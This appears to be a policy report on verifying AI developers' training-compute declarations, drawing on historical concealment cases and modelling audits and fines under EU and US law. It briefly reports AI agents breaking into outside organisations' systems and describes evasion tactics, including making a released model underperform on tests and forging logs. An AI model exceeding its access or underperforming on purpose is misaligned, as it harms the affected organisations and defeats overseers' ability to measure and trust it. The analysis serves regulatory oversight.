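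The people who exposed the cheating weren't looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, and chose cars sold in America as its example, according to CAFEE (2019). CAFEE, an engine research centre at West Virginia University, did the tests. The work cost about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

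*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three cars driven on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Depending on the route, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed within the limit except on hilly rural roads. In the California regulator's laboratory, the first two cars emitted about half the limit or less. Cold engines usually pollute more, but the road tests started with warm engines, so cold starts couldn't explain the difference.

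The report didn't name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified both high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. The road tests didn't reveal the software. Thompson and colleagues could only suggest technical reasons for some of the excess emissions, and they warned against generalising from three cars. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014 and at first denied cheating when regulators confronted it the following summer. On 3 September 2015, 28 months after the road tests ended, its engineers admitted using the software. The company later pleaded guilty to charges that included destroying documents, according to the US Department of Justice.

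### CFC-11 in the air

Scientists also discovered, by accident, undeclared production of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer and that manufacturers used mainly in insulating foam. Governments had agreed under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, to end production by 2010 and to report any production to a United Nations office. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

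*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. It fell by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. The paper calculates that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (± 5,000), to 25% above the earlier average.

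Most of the paper examines innocent explanations for the slower decline. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere, where the gas breaks down, might account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. Leaks from old foam were unlikely to explain the rise, because the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north. After 2012, air rich in CFC-11 at an observatory in Hawaii also began to contain high levels of other industrial gases, and wind patterns linked this air to eastern Asia.

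*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) attributed at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in emissions to eastern China. Investigators on the ground found some of the users and producers. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions reports by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the New York Times that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, and says that Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants. By 2019 the region's emissions had fallen back to their pre-2013 level, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021).

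Total undeclared production is still uncertain. Chinese inspectors found far less of it than the air measurements implied. Much of the gas may still be inside new foam, so production could have been several times larger than the rise in emissions.

### North Korea's plutonium

Inspectors caught North Korea much faster because they could take samples from its nuclear plant. North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first report of its nuclear material on 4 May 1992. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), it declared about 100 grams of separated plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb. It said the plutonium came from a few damaged fuel rods, which it had processed in a single campaign in 1990. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) dates the first inconsistencies to July 1992, two months after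 the declaration.

One inconsistency concerned the plutonium's age. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into another element, americium-241. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, which then starts to build up again, so the ratio of the two works as a clock. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14.3 years, which gives a ratio after t years of

Am/Pu = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

Inspectors in North Korea wiped the inside of the sealed boxes in which technicians had handled fresh plutonium. They dated the residue by its ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241, which is about 5% one year after the plutonium is purified, 10% after two years and 16% after three. The results suggested separate reprocessing campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

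The plutonium also didn't match the waste. If both had come from the same fuel rods, they would have contained the same proportions of plutonium-239, 240 and 241. But the proportion of plutonium-240 differed, which implied that North Korea had processed other rods too. North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the residue in the boxes.

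The samples showed that the declaration was incomplete, but not by how much. The IAEA could say only that the missing plutonium might amount to "grams or kilograms". North Korea had hidden a few tens of grams at most if the extra fuel came from a research reactor, but might have hidden several kilograms if the fuel came from the larger reactor. Albright gives an estimate of 6 to 13 kilograms, or 60 to 130 times the declared amount, and warns that such figures may be too high because nobody wanted to underestimate a possible bomb.

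To settle the amount, the IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites. Satellite photos showed that one was a two-storey building and that earth had later been piled around its lower floor. In April 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement for refusing access to the sites. A year later, North Korea unloaded its reactor too quickly for inspectors to select the fuel rods that would have revealed the reactor's history.

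### Iraq's biological weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles. A special commission, UNSCOM, checked the declarations. Iraq at first denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the United Nations (2005) later described how Iraq had been expanding one since the end of 1986.

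In autumn 1994, UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance for the equipment and growth media (nutrients for growing bacteria) that Iraq had acquired. Iraq had far more growth media than it could explain. The British Iraq Inquiry quotes UNSCOM's conclusion that Iraq's biological declarations were "fundamentally wrong". According to Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995), UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, announced on 1 July 1995 that Iraq had provided information on its biological arsenal, including the whereabouts of 17 tonnes of growth media.

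The accounting had therefore already produced an admission when General Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan on 8 August. The Independent described him as the man considered the architect of Iraq's arms programmes. On 20 August, inspectors obtained a large collection of documents at a farm near Baghdad, according to the United Nations (1995). UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) shows that Ekeus interviewed Kamel two days later, so the inspectors had the documents before they heard his account. Iraq had probably decided that hiding them was pointless because it knew Kamel could talk. *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden* describes Ekeus's October report that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and deployed them.

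The defection also showed that inspectors can become overconfident. In June 1995, UNSCOM believed it had a good overall picture of Iraq's missiles and chemical weapons, and that the remaining uncertainties didn't suggest concealment, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. Yet the United Nations (1999) later divided all of UNSCOM's disarmament work into the periods before and after Kamel's departure, because the documents had changed UNSCOM's understanding so much.

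UNSCOM never completed its biological material balance because it had no firm figures for what Iraq had acquired or used. The United States and Britain later treated gaps in Iraq's accounts as evidence that it still had banned weapons. After they invaded in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles. A verifier could make the same mistake by treating unexplained chip-hours as evidence of hidden training.

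### Soviet whaling

The Soviet Union's underreporting of its whale catches was the longest deception of the five, and people suspected it early. Members of the International Whaling Commission had to report how many whales they caught, with the species, sex and length of each. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that the Soviet Union killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them, a third of the total, out of its reports. (Their figures by species add up to a slightly smaller gap of 177,130.) The false reports began in 1948. Large-scale illegal catches ended in 1972, though some falsification continued for a few more years.

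A commission that checked only the total would have missed much larger errors for individual species, especially protected ones. In the Antarctic, the Soviet Union reported 2,710 humpback whales but killed 48,721, 18 times as many. It also reported about 8,000 more fin whales there than it had caught.

Other whalers saw Soviet ships hunting out of season in the early 1950s. In the early 1960s, humpback populations off eastern Australia and New Zealand collapsed so suddenly that large illegal catches were the only plausible explanation. Soviet ships also returned two metal tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Three scientists who assessed whale numbers for the International Whaling Commission found the Soviet data so odd that they ignored most of it. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had increased its Antarctic fleets from two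 to four, although two could easily have caught its declared share.

None of this led to a formal accusation. The commission had no procedure for one country to report another's violations, and Norwegian whalers feared that an accusation would drive the Soviet Union out of the agreement. Norway proposed international observers in 1954, but they didn't start work until 1972. Soviet ships then carried observers from Japan, which was buying Soviet whale meat at the time. At least some of these observers knew about illegal catches and went along with them.

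Proof came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov revealed the illegal catches in 1994, and Soviet scientists who had kept secret records from the voyages used them to correct the Antarctic figures. Ivashchenko later found the true North Pacific figures in archives in Vladivostok, according to an article in the Vashon Beachcomber.

### Comparing the cases

Each delay in the table runs from the start of the concealment or the first false report to when the falsehood became public or clear to the regulator.

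| Case | Error in the report | First cause for suspicion | Best proof | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Cars that passed the test emitted 5 to 35 times the limit on the road | Road tests | The company's admission | Up to 9 years |
| CFC-11 | Production near zero on paper, while emissions rose by about 13,000 tonnes a year | Air measurements | Regional measurements and the discovery of illegal plants | 5 to 6 years |
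| North Korea | About 100 grams declared, true amount unknown | Samples of plutonium and waste | The same samples, though not for the amount | 2 months |
| Iraq | No biological weapons programme declared | Unexplained growth media | Iraq's admissions and its documents | About 4 years |
| Soviet whaling | A third of the whales missing | Sightings, tags and vanishing humpbacks | Records that scientists and archives had kept | 46 years |

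Independent physical measurements mattered most in the Volkswagen and CFC-11 cases, where the reports looked consistent on paper. In North Korea, measurements exposed a contradiction within the declaration, because the plutonium and the waste couldn't both have the history that North Korea claimed. Inspectors could find the problem with Iraq's growth media through accounting, without advanced instruments. Insiders were decisive in the whaling case and greatly sped up the work in Iraq, but they weren't the first to raise suspicion in either case.

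Measurements were better at exposing false reports than at establishing the true figure. Only the whaling records gave a nearly full count, and in North Korea, where inspectors got few operating records, the amount remained unknown. This is a serious limitation for compute rules, because a developer's duties depend on how much compute it used. An official who proves that a developer left out a training run still has to show that the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

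The amount of evidence had little to do with how long it took to expose concealment. Inspectors disproved North Korea's declaration within two months because they could take their own samples straight away. The whaling commission had evidence for decades but no practical way to act on it. The AI Office is better placed than the commission, since its Scientific Panel can send it formal alerts and employees can report violations. But it could still fail to act on evidence, as the commission did, if officials hesitate to accuse a developer whose cooperation they need.

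The Volkswagen and CFC-11 cases also depended on outsiders who were measuring something for another purpose. AI has a few such outsiders, including Epoch AI and Unemployment Labs, the nonprofit that found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. But they depend on what developers publish.

### What training leaves behind

Compute differs from all five cases because calculations leave no lasting residue in the environment. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, so an observatory in Hawaii could detect emissions from factories thousands of kilometres away. A training run turns electricity into heat, which soon disperses, so nobody can work out what a data centre's chips calculated by taking samples outside it a year later.

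A developer that underreports its training compute still has its chips, just as the Soviet Union still had its whaling fleets when it underreported its catch. A country with twice the ships it needs for its declared catch should have to explain the excess, and so should a developer with far more chips than its declared work requires. However, spare chips are weaker evidence of concealment than spare whaling ships because chips have more other uses.

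Electricity records and invoices, like records of Iraq's growth media, show inputs, which limit the possible output. They also share the weakness of UNSCOM's material balance, because a verifier can't tell how much is missing without reliable figures for both supply and use.

The finished model is the closest equivalent to a plutonium sample, because it can provide evidence against the developer's account of how it was trained. But isotopes decay at fixed rates, whereas the compute needed for a given test score keeps falling as algorithms improve. Comparing chip time with training tokens is closer to the IAEA's comparison of plutonium and waste, since chip time and tokens are both measures of the same training run.

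An AI developer could also use a version of Volkswagen's method. If it knows when an audit will take place, it can run only its declared work during that time and do the rest later. It could also make a released model underperform on well-known tests, which would lower any compute estimate based on those tests. The remedy, which worked for cars, is to measure ordinary operation at times and with tests that the developer can't predict.

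The measurements on Volkswagen's cars were easy to repeat because hundreds of thousands of the cars were on the road. A training run, however, happens once, so a verifier who arrives later depends on the checkpoints and data the developer has kept. Volkswagen's destruction of documents suggests that a duty to keep such records should begin well before anyone suspects a false report.

Most of the errors in these cases were also much larger than the ones that matter near a compute threshold. Volkswagen's cars exceeded the emissions limit many times over, while a developer might need to hide only a tenth of its compute to stay below 10^25 FLOP. The case closest in size is the 25% rise in CFC-11 emissions, which scientists detected thanks to a long and very steady series of measurements. Even then, their margin of error was about half the size of the rise. The cases therefore give more reason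 to expect a verifier to find an omitted run or a hidden cluster than a small shortfall in reported compute.

### The cases nobody found

Like the cases in the studies of corporate fraud, these five are a biased sample because they include only concealment that was discovered. They therefore make detection look faster and more reliable than it is.

Suppose every concealment has a one in ten chance of discovery each year. After ten years, 35% would still be hidden. Those found by then would have lasted less than five years on average, although the average for all of them would be ten. Someone who studied only the known cases would think regulators uncover concealment about twice as fast as they do.

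Later findings related to two of the discoveries suggest that many other cases went undetected. The ICCT reviewed tests of European diesel cars made before road testing became part of the approval process in 2017. It found suspicious levels of nitrogen oxides in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, depending on the group. Volkswagen therefore seems to have differed from other carmakers mainly in being caught first, although the ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, and a high reading makes illegal software likely without proving it.

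Whaling followed the same course. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, papers from 1999 onwards describe routine falsification at whaling stations in Japan, the country that had supplied the observers on Soviet ships. Some of this falsification took place after the international ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986.

A lack of known cases in AI is therefore weak evidence that developers report honestly, especially as the AI Office's enforcement powers are new. The office can't learn how much underreporting goes unnoticed by investigating only the developers it suspects. To estimate that, it would also have to audit some developers at random, including those whose figures look normal.

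## Setting audit rates and penalties that make false reports unprofitable

Random audits would also discourage cheating, because even a developer whose figures look normal would risk being caught. How high that risk needs to be depends on the penalty and on what the developer gains from a false figure.

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A false report doesn't pay when

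p · F ≥ G

where p is the probability of punishment, F is the penalty and G is the gain. Suppose a false figure lets a developer skip its duties and release a model 50 days earlier, and the model earns €1 million a day. The gain is €50 million. If the penalty is €300 million, the developer breaks even at a probability of one in six, and any higher probability makes the false report a bad bet.

Deterrence depends on fining developers as well as detecting their false reports. If a regulator detects half of all false reports but fines only a third of the developers it catches, p is one in six. Delay also weakens the penalty. Volkswagen's deception lasted up to nine years, and at a discount rate of 10% a year, a €300 million fine nine years away is worth only €127 million today. The developer would then break even at a p of 39%.

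However, the cumulative chance of punishment grows the longer the deception lasts. A 3.6% chance each year becomes about one in six over five years, if the evidence survives that long.

### Publish the rate and hide the names

Developers will react to how often the AI Office audits them. Game theorists began studying this problem in the 1960s, for arms control, and call it an inspection game. If the office never audits, developers have a reason to cheat. If they all cheat, it should audit everyone, but then nobody would cheat and the audits would waste staff time. So neither side can settle on a fixed choice, and in equilibrium the office audits at random, just often enough for a developer to break even:

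a = G / (d · F)

Here a is the share of developers audited and d is the chance that an audit of a false figure leads to punishment. In the example, if d is 50%, the office must audit one developer in three.

In this game, a higher fine doesn't reduce cheating, because the office responds by auditing less, until developers again break even on cheating. The office can avoid this by publicly committing to an audit rate slightly above the break-even point and keeping to it even when audits find nothing. It should publish the rate but not which developers it will audit or when, since a developer that knows it won't be audited this year faces no risk.

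Auditing one in three developers each year seems feasible. With 30 developers, that would mean ten audits. If each took four officials three months, the audits would take ten person-years, about a quarter of a 40-person unit's annual staff time. The audit rate should be higher for developers with more to gain from underreporting, such as those with models just below 10^25 FLOP. The random selection must also include developers that haven't notified the office of any model.

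### Certainty and severity

In Becker's condition, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the probability of punishment. Fines cost much less than audits, so the cheapest policy would be to audit very rarely and impose enormous fines. But Becker noted that people with court experience thought the probability had the greater effect.

Research on taxes supports prioritizing detection. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), a study of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, found almost no evasion on income that employers or banks also reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Letters threatening an audit made people declare more of this self-reported income. A developer's compute figure is also self-reported, which is a good argument for getting cloud companies to report chip-hours directly.

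Threatening close inspection can backfire with well-advised taxpayers. In 1995, Minnesota told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine their next returns. Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001) found that people with low and middle incomes paid more tax, but people with high incomes reported less tax than a comparison group. The researchers suggested that wealthy taxpayers treated the return as an opening bid in a negotiation. A large developer with good lawyers might do the same with its compute figure, especially if it expects months of friendly dialogue before any penalty.

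Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*. One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, almost entirely because other mills saw that the regulator was willing to impose fines. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect. Imposing a first fine for a false compute figure could therefore matter more than how large the fine is.

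These studies suggest that a high maximum fine achieves little if developers think nobody will impose it. But none of them directly compares a larger fine with a more likely one, and taxpayers and paper mills are not much like AI developers.

### What the law can take away

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, sets the maximum fine for a model developer at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is the €300 million used in the example. A company with a turnover of €100 million faces at most €15 million, so even if it were certain to be fined, that wouldn't deter it from a false report that gained it €50 million.

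The table shows the largest gain that each maximum fine would deter if the probability of punishment were one in six.

| Law and developer | Largest fine | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| EU, turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | €50 million |
| EU, turnover of €1 billion | €30 million | €5 million |
| EU, turnover of €100 million | €15 million | €2.5 million |
| California, one violation | $1 million | $170,000 |
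| New York, first violation | $1 million | $170,000 |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $500,000 |
| Proposed US federal law, violation lasting a year | $91 million | $15 million |

These are maximum fines. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the offence and keep the fine proportionate. If it fined the €10 billion company a tenth of the maximum, the company would still make €20 million from its false figure after paying the fine.

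For the smaller company, the power to take a model off the market matters more than the fine. *Article 93* lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". Suppose the company earns €40 million a year in profit from the model in Europe. Losing three years of that profit and paying the fine would cost it €135 million, so a 37% chance of punishment would deter it. But the company would certainly argue that a three-year ban was disproportionate if it had understated its compute by a tenth. The Commission might find it easier to designate the model as posing systemic risk, which would impose the duties the company had avoided and end its gain from underreporting.

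California's fines are too small to deter much. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code*, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a prohibited statement or breaking its own safety framework. If a developer had a one-in-six chance of being caught, deterring a $50 million gain would take $300 million in fines, or 300 violations at the maximum. A false compute figure might count as a violation if it made a statement about catastrophic risk materially misleading. The fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and only the Attorney General can sue.

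New York's RAISE Act isn't much tougher. According to Governor Hochul's December 2025 announcement, the law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and covers false statements as well as missing reports. Even if the state imposed the maximum fine for every violation, a developer's total fines wouldn't exceed $50 million until the 18th.

A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 takes a better approach, because the maximum penalty would grow with the length of the deception, as the gain often does. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The maximum fine for a single violation would reach $50 million after 200 days.

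### Who can investigate

The AI Office can begin with a written request under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act (European Commission), which lets it demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This is useful against a developer that has not disclosed a model, because the developer must then answer, and a misleading answer could itself be an offence. The developer is responsible for the answer even if its lawyers wrote it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a misleading answer at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 sets it at 3% or €15 million.

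If the information isn't sufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what they can ask to see, including source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Their access can be as broad as that of the developer's own employees. An official could use the parameters to check the model's size. But hosting infrastructure is where a model runs, so a developer could argue that the regulation doesn't cover the cluster that trained it.

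The regulation also lets the Commission block a model before opening formal proceedings, but only in urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage. A wrong compute figure would seldom qualify without other evidence of danger. The Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the offence or, if the offence continues, from the day it ends. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of about ten years. A developer that never notifies a model is probably committing a continuing offence. A single false answer is easier to treat as a one-off offence, so a developer that gives one could hope the five years run out before it is fined.

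According to the law firm WSGR, developers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The nine models that Epoch AI estimates at between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP all appear to predate 2 August 2025. If they were on the European market by then, their developers have little to fear from an audit until August 2027.

Staffing limits how often the office can use these powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that the AI safety unit had about 40 people. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Staff also have to deal with cyberattacks, safety tests and copyright, so assigning a quarter of the current unit to compute audits would be a large commitment.

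### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says the office expected developers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk. Developers of models that do pose such risk were also asked about their additional duties. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers, most of which had no informal contact with the office. A Commission spokesman said that one set of questions concerned safety and security, and the other mainly copyright and transparency.

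In October, the EU AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic became public. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems, and that the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the office later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

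No enforcement action reported so far has accused a developer of misstating its compute. The closest is the Commission's August questioning about systemic risk, since the 10^25 compute threshold is one of the criteria for it. The Commission hasn't published its questions, which may have included a request for a compute figure. In November, several civil-society groups sent European leaders an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' compute declarations.

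The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which could perhaps include a company misleading customers by understating its compute to look efficient. But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order first, and can then seek fines if the company violates the order. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the FTC had demanded documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, but compute wasn't among the reported subjects.

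### Adding up the odds

A regulator that uses several kinds of evidence doesn't need any one of them to work most of the time. Suppose that recalculating compute from logs exposes a false figure 30% of the time, chip-hour reconciliation 20%, power data 10% and reports from employees 15%. These odds are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. If the four checks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

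1 − 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 57%

Adding the percentages would give 75%, which is too high because some false figures would fail more than one check. If every detected case led to a fine, a 57% chance of detection would be more than enough to deter the €10 billion company. It would deter the €100 million company only if the company stood to gain no more than €8.6 million.

But the first three checks often rely on the developer's own records, so they tend to fail together if those records are forged. A developer that forges its scheduler logs can make the training time look right and the chip-hours add up. If it also supplies the power readings, it can make those agree too.

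Suppose half of dishonest developers forge their records so well that all three checks fail. The other half are careless, and the checks catch them 60%, 40% and 20% of the time, twice as often as before. Each check's average detection rate is unchanged. With reports from employees included, the regulator would catch 84% of the careless developers and 15% of the careful ones, or 49% overall.

The drop from 57% to 49% understates the problem. The careful forger faces only a 15% chance of a €300 million fine, so its expected loss is €45 million, which is less than the €50 million it gains by cheating. The system therefore deters only developers that forge less skillfully.

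Making one check independent of the developer would change this. If the power readings came from the grid company's meter and still exposed 10% of false figures, the careful forger's risk of being caught would rise from 15% to 24%, bringing its expected loss to about €70 million. A weak check that the developer can't influence may therefore be worth more than a stronger one that relies on the developer's records.

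Auditors can also have an incentive to misreport. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit, when true emissions were usually higher. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution. A compute auditor chosen by the developer would have the same incentive to report a figure just below a legal threshold, such as 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP when the threshold is 10^25.

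More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of four independent checks wrongly flags 5% of honest developers, about 19% of honest developers will fail at least one. Regulators should therefore question a developer that fails a check, and fine it only if they can prove its report was false.

### Honest errors and corrected reports

The European fine applies only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. This requirement matters because honest developers using different methods can get different totals, and the Commission allows a 30% margin. Fining a careful developer for an unavoidable error would deter nothing and encourage others to overstate their compute. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, California also has a good-faith exception for reasonable statements.

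Documentation is the best way to distinguish error from fraud. A developer that recorded its method and assumptions before the audit but chose a poor estimate should only have to correct the figure. One that forgot to count 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data was probably negligent, while altered logs are strong evidence of intent to deceive.

A developer that has already filed a false figure also needs a reason to correct it. If the penalty is the same whether it confesses or is caught, it will keep quiet and hope to avoid detection. The Commission could offer a lower fine to developers that come forward, since Article 101 already requires it to consider any binding commitments a developer has made.

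The discount is hard to set. Suppose the €10 billion company has collected half of its €50 million gain, and the chance of punishment is one in six. If it confesses, it loses the remaining €25 million, so confession pays only if the reduced fine is below €25 million. But with no fine at all, a developer could profit from filing a low figure for a while and then correct it.

Making the developer repay what it has gained would prevent that. Confessing would then cost €50 million in total, the same as the expected fine for staying silent. The offer would appeal mainly to developers whose risk of being caught has risen since they filed, perhaps because an engineer who knows the true figure has resigned. The office should therefore keep the offer open permanently, but withdraw it from any developer it selects for audit.

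When several companies have split a training run among them, the office could give full immunity only to the first to confess, as cartel enforcers do. Each company would then have to worry that another would confess first.

### Making executives sign

A fine on the company may not deter the manager who chose the false figure, because shareholders pay it and the manager may have left by then. Personal liability would help, particularly in small companies, where the maximum fine is too low to deter false reports. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

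The AI Act has no equivalent for compute. A company's authorised representatives must answer the AI Office's requests, but Article 101 allows fines only against the company. A signed statement from an executive would at least make it harder to blame a junior engineer for a false report.

An executive could honestly sign a false certificate because nobody told them about a missing run. The certificate should therefore state the total compute, number of chips, training time, parameters and tokens, and name the engineer who supplied each figure. It should also state that the list of runs is complete. Prison would be excessive for a wrong estimate, so criminal penalties should apply only to people who knew that the figure was false.

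### Penalties that backfire

Very harsh penalties can reduce the information a regulator gets. If publishing a figure could expose a developer to a huge fine and staying silent carries no penalty, the developer will stay silent. California and New York are more exposed to this problem than the EU because they don't require a figure. In the EU, the maximum fine for ignoring a formal request is the same as for answering it falsely, so silence is no longer the safer choice once the AI Office asks.

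Developers can also protect themselves by keeping fewer records. Failing to keep required logs and checkpoints should therefore carry its own penalty, at least as high as the likely fine for what the records might reveal. Otherwise a developer with something to hide would do better to delete the records.

The fine should also rise with the amount of hidden compute. If the fine is the same for leaving out 10% as for leaving out 90%, a developer that has decided to cheat might as well leave out 90%. A fine that rises steeply would also make it easier to penalize small, well-documented errors lightly.

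Lawmakers can also deter false reports by reducing what developers gain from them. At present, a developer takes on all the duties for systemic risk when its compute estimate rises from 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If some duties, such as basic reporting, began at 5 × 10^24 and the most expensive began only at higher levels, a developer would save less by staying just below any one threshold, and smaller fines would be enough to deter underreporting. Raising the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues propose, would apply the same sudden increase in duties to a different group of developers.
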